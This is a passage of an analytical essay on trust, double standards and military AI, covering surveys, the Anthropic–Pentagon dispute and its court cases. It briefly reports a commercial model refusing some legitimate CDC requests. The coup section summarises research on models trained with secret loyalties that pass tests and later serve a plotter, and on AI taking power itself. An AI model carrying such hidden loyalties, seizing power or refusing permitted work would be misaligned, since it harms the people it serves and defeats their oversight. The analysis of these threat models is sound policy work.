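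In a 2017 talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Gusterson called this way of thinking "nuclear orientalism". One of his examples was the American reaction to India's 1998 nuclear tests. Michael Krepon, an arms-control expert, said that security was not India's reason for testing, even though India borders nuclear-armed China. Gusterson also observed that an American president could condemn North Korea for testing a missile in the same week the United States tested one, and hardly anyone would call this hypocritical.

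He also disputes that democracy makes nuclear weapons safe. Britain, France and the United States all decided to acquire them without public or parliamentary debate. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and Richard Nixon once told congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and millions of people would be dead in 25 minutes.

The American safety record gives Gusterson's argument some support. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an American radar station detected a satellite near Cuba just as someone loaded a test tape that simulated a Soviet attack. The station reported an attack, and officials realized the mistake only when no bomb exploded.

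The debate over military AI has a similar double standard. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House accused competitors of deploying AI with little regard for human oversight, but the Pentagon had made deep cuts to its own testing office the year before. Outsiders know much less about how China tests its weapons. That is a good reason to consider a wide range of possible accident rates, but it is not evidence that Chinese engineers are careless.

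### When a record counts as evidence

Some differences in trust rest on evidence rather than the prejudice Gusterson criticises. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is good evidence about how Russia might use better drones. A government's institutions can be evidence too. Whether generals can use nuclear weapons on their own authority probably depends on how independent the armed forces are, how secure the regime feels and whether a neighbour has a stronger conventional army. Researchers can study all of these without assuming that some nations are more rational than others.

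The arms-control analyst William Potter, whom Gusterson quotes, argued that public opinion could restrain democracies such as Japan, Sweden and Canada from acquiring nuclear weapons, but would matter much less in countries without a strong democratic tradition. Gusterson's reply about Britain, France and the United States is a good answer to the claim that democracies consult their citizens before building such weapons, but a weaker one to the claim that democracies are better at correcting mistakes, because a newspaper or a court can expose an accident even in a programme that voters never approved.

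It is fairer to ask the same questions about every developer, including one's own government. These include whether it has used force to take territory, whether it investigates its accidents and publishes the results, and whether anyone can overrule a commander who wants to field a system early. The answers will not always favour the United States, which is also the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war.

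Some events say much more about a rival's aims than others. Suppose that a planner puts the chance that a rival is aggressive at 30 per cent. The rival then shows new combat drones at a parade. If an aggressive government would hold such a parade 90 per cent of the time and a purely defensive one 80 per cent of the time, the chance that the rival is aggressive becomes:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.33

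The parade tells the planner something about the rival's drones but almost nothing about its intentions, because both types of government like to show off new weapons. Now suppose that the rival invades a neighbour instead, which an aggressive government would do 30 per cent of the time and a defensive one only 2 per cent of the time:

0.3 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.87

The numbers are invented, but an analyst using the method would catch the common mistake of treating any impressive new weapon as proof of hostile aims.

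India's view of its neighbours shows how hard it is to tell distrust based on a country's record from prejudice. India saw Pakistan's nuclear programme as a threat to its existence because Pakistan had repeatedly tried to change the borders in South Asia, according to an analysis quoted in War Prevention Initiative's *Indian U.S. nuclear weapon discourse share beliefs of superiority*. It saw China's nuclear weapons mainly as part of the Cold War rivalry between the great powers. Yet China had defeated India in a border war in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test, so India would have had reason to fear China too if it had judged only by past conduct. The same article argues that American discussion of India's nuclear technology treats India as potentially irresponsible, so a country can be the target of a double standard and still apply one to its neighbour.

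### Chinese assessments of American military AI

Chinese and American officials accuse each other's countries of much the same things. On 11 March 2026 a reporter asked Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI and that American forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. According to Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create ‘Terminator’ world* (2026), Jiang answered that unrestricted military use of AI would erode ethical restraint and accountability in war and "risk technological runaway". He objected to giving AI too much influence over decisions about war and giving algorithms power over life and death. He said the result could resemble *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which machines fight humans.

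In the Chinese text on QQ News, Jiang also opposed using an advantage in AI to seek absolute military hegemony or to harm other countries' sovereignty and territorial security. He wanted the United Nations to be at the centre of international talks on AI. He said people must stay in charge of military AI, and China Daily (2026) reports that he wanted all relevant weapon systems to be under human control.

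Trust in American aims would address Jiang's complaint about sovereignty, but not his warning about runaway technology, which concerns competence. A Chinese planner who thought the United States was entirely friendly would still have reason to worry about its technology running out of control, just as British aircrews had reason to worry about American Patriot missiles.

The mirroring is even closer in cyber operations. In early March 2026 Shenzhen TV asked the Chinese foreign ministry about reports that the Pentagon was talking to American companies about AI tools that would automatically search China's power grids and other sensitive networks for weaknesses to exploit in a conflict. One person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had described this as a response to China's behaviour and its "lack of guardrails". Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, replied that the United States had "long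 been the leading source of instability in cyberspace" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). American intelligence agencies say that China is already preparing access to American networks. Each government can therefore present its own intrusions as a response to the other's.

Jiang Tianjiao, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, told China Daily that large language models are not yet predictable, stable or secure enough for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Fudan Development Institute's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought that battlefield errors could do grave humanitarian harm and make international conflict more likely, and that deep integration of AI into the American armed forces could stimulate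 a global arms race. Anthropic has expressed similar doubts about fully autonomous weapons. Jiang's technical argument does not depend on who owns the model, so it applies equally to Chinese weapons that use such models.

Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, a Beijing think tank, is mainly concerned with American aims. At a conference in Malaysia in September 2026, he accused Washington of "weaponising and militarising AI" in everything from ballistic missiles to everyday software. He added that China would "never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" and suggested that its open-source models could help prevent that. ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026) relays his remarks from the South China Morning Post.

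Chinese government spokesmen also reject the idea that China's own AI is a threat. When American companies called it one, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that AI affects the common well-being of humanity and that all sides should develop it openly and inclusively. China.com's military channel headlined his remarks with the claim that stories about an AI threat serve nobody's interests.

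These are public statements, and the Chinese government benefits from making the United States look reckless. The statements don't show what Chinese generals say to each other or how likely they think an American attack is, but they are consistent with American intelligence reports that Beijing regards the United States as an aggressor.

Gao probably meant his promise to resist dominance as a defence of China, but an American official could take it as proof that China will build military AI whatever Washington does. American talk of dominance gives Chinese officials similar evidence about the United States. Wendt, like Jervis, thinks such distrust can reinforce itself.

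He thinks states can also reverse this process, as the Soviet Union did with its policies of reassurance in the late 1980s. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 troops. Western governments could watch tanks and soldiers leave eastern Europe. A government that promised to remove autonomous targeting from its drones would find it much harder to prove it had done so.

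### Americans and foreign AI weapons

Americans' support for AI weapons depends heavily on whether other countries are developing them. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit group concerned with American competitiveness, surveyed 3,128 American adults online between 25 April and 5 May 2025. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 48 per cent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for military conflicts and 39 per cent supported it. When the question supposed that another country was developing such weapons, support rose to 53 per cent, and strong support rose from 12 to 25 per cent.

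The headline mentions China, but the result Axios reports concerns "another country". The figures do not show that people would have reacted differently to weapons built in France, though they may well have been thinking of China.

*AI on the Battlefield?* reports an experiment in which researchers surveyed 2,500 people in the United States. They told some that rival countries were already developing lethal autonomous weapons, and others that allies were. Support for American weapons of this kind rose in both groups. If distrust of the foreign developer were the whole explanation, news about allies should have had little effect. People might also think a weapon is more acceptable, more useful or more certain to be developed if friendly governments want it too.

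The same researchers found that foreign competition did not change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. An American can therefore want the country to match a foreign programme and also want a treaty to restrain both. Wanting both is reasonable for someone who thinks the two countries are in a stag hunt.

In an experiment by Michael Horowitz, 48 per cent of participants opposed autonomous weapons and 38 per cent supported them when given no prompting. More people accepted the weapons after reading that they would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva, criticised polls that give people reasons before asking for their opinion, and objected that Horowitz had tested only reasons in favour. He had not told anyone that the weapons might malfunction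 or kill civilians, although people in her own earlier survey had raised such worries themselves.

Carpenter's criticism also applies to the Gallup result. The 53 per cent figure shows how people answer when they have just considered a foreign weapon rather than, for example, an accident with an American one. In a real debate, though, politicians would constantly remind voters of foreign weapons, so the prompted figure may predict what voters would accept better than answers to the neutral questions she prefers.

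### The enemy's identity and the weapon's error rate

People might also judge an autonomous weapon by the enemy it would attack. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes how Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Anja Dahlmann tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

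Information about targeting risk affected support in much the same way in all four countries, while the identity of the enemy had no significant effect. Support was higher in China than in the other three.

The experiment is weaker evidence about trust than it first appears. It varied whether the weapon would attack a terrorist group or an aggressive state, not who had built it. People also have good reason to distrust both of these enemies, so the experiment did not compare a trusted country with a distrusted one.

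Earlier American evidence also shows an effect of targeting risk. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, 999 Americans read about a commander choosing between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one in a UN-approved operation against insurgents. Most disliked the autonomous drone at first, but opinion moved quickly in its favour when they read that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Telling them that military leaders would take responsibility for civilian deaths made no clear difference.

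People respond to evidence about competence, at least when a researcher gives them an exact error rate. No government could give them an equally reliable figure for a rival's drones, and few governments publish one for their own drones.

### Trust in major powers in nine countries

The broadest evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), which surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from searching satellite images for supply routes to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. The survey also asked how much respondents trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world.

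People were not generally hostile to military AI. They liked the fully autonomous lethal system least in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

Jungherr and colleagues then estimated how support changed with each attitude when the others stayed the same. The last column below shows each estimate multiplied by six, to compare people at opposite ends of the scale.

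| Attitude | Change in support per point | Change from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.45 | +2.7 |
| Military force is sometimes necessary | +0.17 | +1.0 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.10 | +0.6 |
| International rules and cooperation work | +0.10 | +0.6 |
| Major powers behave responsibly | −0.02 | −0.1 |

Trust in major powers hardly mattered overall. General enthusiasm for AI mattered far more, which suggests that many people judge military AI by what they think of AI in everyday life.

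On average, trust was only weakly linked to support for military AI, but the link varied between countries. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia supported military AI somewhat more. In the United States and the United Kingdom, people who trusted the United States supported military AI more. Even these links were small. Among Finns, support differed by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale between people who trusted Russia completely and people who didn't trust it at all.

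Trust in China had no clear link to support in any of the nine countries. This result is surprising in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, and in the United States, whose leaders cite China as their main argument for military AI.

Jungherr and colleagues did not plan this breakdown by country before collecting the data. It covers 27 combinations of country and major power, so one or two results might look meaningful by chance. The results for Russia are more convincing because they appear in four European countries that all have reason to watch the war in Ukraine. The survey did not include Ukraine, Russia, Israel or India, where people have had more direct experience of drones in war.

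### Machine-learning researchers in 2019

In an older survey, described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked experts directly whom they trusted with AI. In September and October 2019, they contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 answered at least some questions. The survey asked researchers to suppose that various organisations could strongly shape advanced AI, and to rate how far they trusted each one to do so in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

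Researchers working in the United States gave the American military an average trust score of 0.73, below the score for "not too much trust". The American public had given it 1.56 on a similar question in 2018. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, giving it 1.74 compared with the public's 1.06.

Researchers also had little trust in the Chinese military. Among those working in the United States, people who had gone to university in America trusted it significantly less than those who had done so in China. Both groups had access to much the same technical knowledge, so the difference probably came from their experience of the two countries, their sources of news or their loyalties.

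The researchers considered it less important than the public did to manage the risks of competition between the United States and China over AI, rating it 1.77 out of 3 compared with the public's 2.52. Their objections to military work depended on the use. While 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons.

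These figures describe opinion before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and before most people had used a chatbot. Only 17 per cent of the researchers answered, and those with strong views may have been more likely to do so. The question also combined aims with competence, so a researcher could have given an army a low score either because its goals seemed harmful or because its officers seemed unlikely to understand the technology.

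### Support for building and perceived risk

Most of these surveys measured support for weapons, not how dangerous people think the weapons are. In the baseline example, building is the better choice as long as own-programme risk is below 4.4. Someone who puts that risk at 1 and someone who puts it at 4 should therefore both support building, and a poll that asked only about support would not show the fourfold difference in their risk estimates.

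The nine-country survey contains a real case of this. Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but those people supported it slightly more. One explanation is the security dilemma, in which people who think AI is powerful and dangerous may not want their country to be without it when others have it. Another is that people who pay attention to AI see both its risks and its uses as large. The survey took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

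For the same reason, it cannot show that distrust of Russia makes Finns support military AI. A Finn who lives near the border or follows the war closely might both distrust Russia and want better weapons. Some people may even favour strong armed forces first and find reasons to distrust Russia afterwards. *AI on the Battlefield?* gives better evidence of cause and effect because researchers controlled what people read, but they varied news of foreign programmes, not trust.

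A more useful experiment would describe the drone swarm from the earlier table and tell each participant, at random, that it belonged to Britain, China or their own army. Participants would then estimate the chances of an accident and of an attack separately. If they thought the British drones were less likely to malfunction than Chinese drones with the same software and training, the experiment would show that their friendly view of Britain had influenced a technical judgement. None of these surveys asked such a question.

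### Trust in the baseline example

In the baseline example, the state expects to lose 10 if it holds back and 8.6 if it builds. Suppose that it comes to trust its rival's aims more and now thinks the rival is 40 per cent less likely to use the system against it. The harm from the rival's system then falls by 40 per cent whether or not the state has its own, so h_r falls from 20 to 12 and h_b from 8 to 4.8:

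loss from restraint = 0.5 × 12 = 6

loss from building = 3 + 0.7 × 4.8 = 6.36

Restraint is now slightly better. Trusting the rival more does not reduce the 3 units of risk from the state's own programme, which depend on its own engineers and crews. The two choices are equal when trust reduces the harm by about 32 per cent.

The state could be wrong about its rival. If it holds back but the harms are still 20 and 8, it loses 10, which is 1.4 more than if it had built. If it builds although the rival deserved its trust, it loses 6.36, which is only 0.36 more than if it had held back. With these numbers, the state should hold back only if it is at least about 80 per cent sure that its more favourable view of the rival is correct. If that view implied a 60 per cent fall in harm instead of 40 per cent, the state would lose 4 by holding back and 5.24 by building, and would need to be only about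 53 per cent sure.

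## When developers and citizens distrust their own state

People can also distrust the army that is supposed to protect them. A government that misuses its military AI may harm its own citizens.

The US Army has spied on Americans before. In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former captain in Army intelligence, revealed in *The Washington Monthly* that nearly 1,000 plainclothes Army investigators were tracking political protests across the country. The Army said it had to prepare for riots, but it also kept files on peaceful groups. It ended most of this surveillance after the disclosure and Senate hearings.

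That programme needed many people, and one former officer was enough to expose it. With AI, far fewer people could do the same work. Software can already transcribe calls, recognise faces and match records, and American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A few analysts could follow people whom nobody would have had time to watch in 1970. Anthropic told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

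### Soldiers who refuse

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners trying to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Two years earlier Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Group Army, had refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and the army went in under other officers and killed hundreds of people, if not more.

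Refusal therefore works only if enough people refuse. Suppose a leader needs ten units to carry out an unlawful order, and each commander has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11 per cent. If machines that always obey replace eight of the units, only two commanders can refuse, and the chance that all ten units obey rises to 64 per cent. Real refusals are not independent, because soldiers watch what others do and leaders pick units they trust. But replacing people with obedient machines would still leave fewer people who could refuse.

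A developer could train a military model to refuse unlawful orders, and every copy might then refuse them. But a single design decision by whoever trains the model would replace thousands of soldiers' separate decisions about whether to obey, and anyone able to retrain the model could reverse it. A model might also refuse a lawful order by mistake in the middle of a battle.

Soldiers sometimes misuse their independence. The Chilean armed forces overthrew an elected government in 1973, and weapons that obeyed only lawful orders would have made that coup harder.

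### Could a few people take over a democracy?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI more capable than people at most tasks could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Their claim does not cover the software in today's drones.

The argument starts from the premise that nobody can now take or hold power alone. A plotter needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to keep the government running and technicians to keep communications working. History supports this well, although the number of people needed varies widely. A coup can succeed with a few battalions if everyone else waits to see who wins.

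It then assumes that AI could do most of this work, which is the premise furthest from present experience. The drones in Ukraine still need pilots, and all armies need people to repair, fuel and load their weapons. A new government would also need tax officials, power-station workers and a population that at least tolerated it. But the argument does not require AI to replace everyone, because a plotter who had replaced most of the army would have to persuade far fewer people.

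The next premise is that a few people could control the AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could openly order that military systems obey him alone. Someone at an AI company could train models with a secret loyalty, and those models would pass the army's tests and later act on the plotter's instructions. Or a few officials or executives could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons until nobody could resist the group.

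Finally, for a coup to succeed, the existing checks must fail. A coup is illegal with or without AI, but judges depend on other people to enforce their rulings, and a law is little help once those people have been replaced or outgunned. Laws are more useful earlier, when they can forbid the army from buying systems that one person controls.

A better objection is that rival agencies could check one another. The United States has several armed services and intelligence agencies, a National Guard in every state and thousands of police forces, so a president who controlled one service's machines would still face the others. This protection weakens if they all use the same model, because one secret loyalty could then affect them all. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and want auditors to search models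 for secret loyalties.

A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* adds that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. The AI might then take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could end democratic government and then lose control of the AI.

The conclusion is plausible for AI much more capable than today's, though no one can reliably estimate its probability. It matters now because armies are already deciding whose orders their software should follow and whether a supplier may build it to refuse orders.

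### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over who sets the limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

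In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them, and Hindustan Times reports that 25 pages shrank to two conditions. Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy then required a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He objected to mass surveillance partly because he thought the law had not caught up with AI, so even a lawful use might be dangerous.

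He met Hegseth on 24 February. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The judge in the case, Rita Lin, later pointed out that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

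Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

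### A ban with exceptions

The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic but required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that American forces used Anthropic's models in the war against Iran after the talks collapsed.

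In mid-July 2026 the Air Force wrote to many of the largest military contractors, telling them to remove Anthropic's products from all software in their weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Within a month the contractors learned they could ignore the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

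The NSA never stopped using Mythos, Anthropic's hacking model, even though the Pentagon had called Anthropic a danger to its supply chain. The NSA apparently thought losing Mythos would be a greater danger. Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had said in May that the government was treating Mythos as "a separate national security moment". The model's supporters, including the former official who compared giving it up to "unilateral disarmament", appealed to the fear of falling behind.

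Fear of falling behind does not explain every retreat. The Air Force may simply have wanted to avoid an expensive removal that a court might make pointless, since the new instruction to contractors could change again with the outcome of the litigation. The Pentagon also continued to replace Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were close to moving all classified AI work to other models. In November Michael said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

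General-purpose models were easier to replace because other companies sold them. A Pentagon official said the department had integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. The ban was weakest for a specialised model that the NSA thought it could not easily replace. For the same reason, a supplier's refusal matters most when nobody else can provide the same thing.

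### Opposite rulings in California and Washington

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., on 9 March because the two designations rested on different laws. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation challenged there. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict".

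Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case on 27 August. By then the government had dropped its main technical argument, that the company could secretly access Claude inside military systems after delivery. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings engineers cannot fully explain, and relied instead on a loss of "trust" in a company that criticised it. Lin held that the sanctions were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, and that the designation also broke the law it was based on. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

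The D.C. Circuit, however, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

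The judges also emphasized different facts about how much control Anthropic has. Lin accepted that the two limits existed only in the contract, that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and that it could not directly see how the military used Claude. The D.C. majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). These descriptions can both be true, because a company may be unable to interfere with a delivered model but still have shaped what it refuses to do during training. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked to fix the problem.

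The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remains in force. It lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but it does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had interpreted a law aimed at "hostile foreign actors" so broadly that it could apply to any government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

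Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take Anthropic's case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. News outlets had reported no decision by 4 December.

Both cases concern only what the government may do to a supplier that refuses to help it use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Neither will settle whether the government may use AI for those purposes.

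### An elected government or a cautious supplier

The Pentagon's best argument is democratic. Voters elect the president, Congress writes the laws and funds the armed forces, and nobody elected Amodei. A company's executives should not be able to forbid a lawful use because they think the law is too permissive. Their restrictions could also get people killed. A defensive system may have to fire at incoming missiles faster than an operator can approve each shot. During the attack, a commander should not have to wonder whether this counts as "lethal autonomous warfare" under a software contract, or whether the model will refuse.

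This argument also gives the Pentagon some reason to worry about its contractors. If a contractor builds a weapon with Claude, the weapon may have Claude's limits. Michael made this point on CNBC in November, when he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are broader than the two still in dispute in February, so his example overstates what Anthropic was refusing by then.

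Anthropic's best argument is that suppliers know things about their products that customers do not. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding how the models fail, not from doubting its expertise in running operations. An engineer who knows that a part will break under a certain load is right not to sell it for that load, even if the customer may lawfully use it that way. Restricting the models to lawful uses is also a weak limit here, because American law does not ban autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

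Amodei also accepted that the government makes military decisions. He repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, which makes it harder to describe his refusal as an attempt to control the armed forces. But Anthropic could be sincere and still be wrong about what is safe. It also benefits from its reputation for caution, although it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

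The two arguments conflict less than the litigation suggests. An elected government can decide how to use its weapons without forcing a particular company to supply them, because it can buy elsewhere if that company refuses. The Pentagon had a strong case for ending the contract and a reasonable one for keeping Claude out of contractors' weapons. It had a much weaker case for stopping those contractors from using Claude in unrelated civilian work.

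### What each safeguard can stop

A company's refusal is only one of the checks on domestic misuse, and probably not the strongest.

| Safeguard | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | A whole class of uses, whoever supplies the AI | Exceptions, slow change, needs enforcement |
| Directive 3000.09 | Fielding of a poorly tested autonomous weapon | The Pentagon can change it or waive its reviews |
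| Courts | A specific unlawful act or sanction | Slow, deferential in wartime, needs someone able to sue |
| Contract terms | Use of one company's product | Hard to monitor, and the state can switch supplier |
| Congressional oversight | Programmes that Congress knows about and will not fund | Secrecy and party loyalty |

Legislation has the broadest reach. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the armed forces from enforcing domestic law, whether with soldiers or drones. The Insurrection Act lets a president use troops at home in some emergencies, and an unscrupulous president might declare an emergency in order to use it. Congress could close the gap that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar by requiring military AI to refuse unlawful orders and barring any single official from changing its instructions alone. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply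 chain label* mentions a much more modest Senate bill on incident reporting by large Pentagon AI suppliers.

Directive 3000.09 helps prevent accidents. The 2023 version requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Trump has ordered an update to the directive. The directive would do little against deliberate misuse, because it does not cover surveillance software and a weapon can pass every test before a leader uses it against citizens.

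Courts can stop misuse only if somebody brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who sued could not show that the government would certainly intercept their messages. People monitored by a secret AI system may face the same problem. Even Anthropic, which knew what the government had done to it, waited six months for Lin's final ruling.

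Contract terms can work faster, because a supplier can refuse before any harm occurs. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. Training a model to refuse certain tasks is a more effective barrier, but under the D.C. Circuit's reading, such training can help justify a designation. If that reading stands, a company will take a risk by building in a refusal that the Pentagon has not asked for. The safest way to get machines that refuse unlawful orders would then be for Congress to require them.

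Congress can also demand information and withhold money. It has ordered the Pentagon to report through 2029 on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Senate hearings after Pyle's disclosures show that oversight can end a domestic spying programme, but the senators learned of that programme from a magazine, after the Army had been running it for years.

### Counting misuse in own-programme risk

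In the baseline example, the risk from the state's own programme (*a*) is 3, and the state expects to lose 8.6 by building and 10 by holding back. An observer who also fears domestic misuse might put *a* at 5. The expected loss from building is then 5 + 0.7 × 8 = 10.6, so holding back is better. This observer can agree with the Pentagon about the rival's intentions, the quality of its weapons and how likely it is to field them, and still oppose the programme.

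The extra 2 units could come from a small chance of losing democratic government. If that would be ten times as harmful as facing a rival's system without one's own, it would count as 200 units of harm, and a 1 per cent chance of it would add 2. A 0.7 per cent chance would make the two choices equal. Nobody can estimate such a probability accurately enough to say whether it is above or below 0.7 per cent.

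Some of this danger may exist even if the armed forces hold back, because a government can also misuse commercial AI or the systems its police buy. If half of the extra risk remained under restraint, the expected loss from restraint would rise from 10 to 11, and building would be slightly better again at 10.6. If restraint avoided all of the extra risk, but building with safeguards halved it, the expected loss would be 9.6 from building and 10 from restraint. The observer could then support the programme without trusting the government any more than before, provided the safeguards were in place first.
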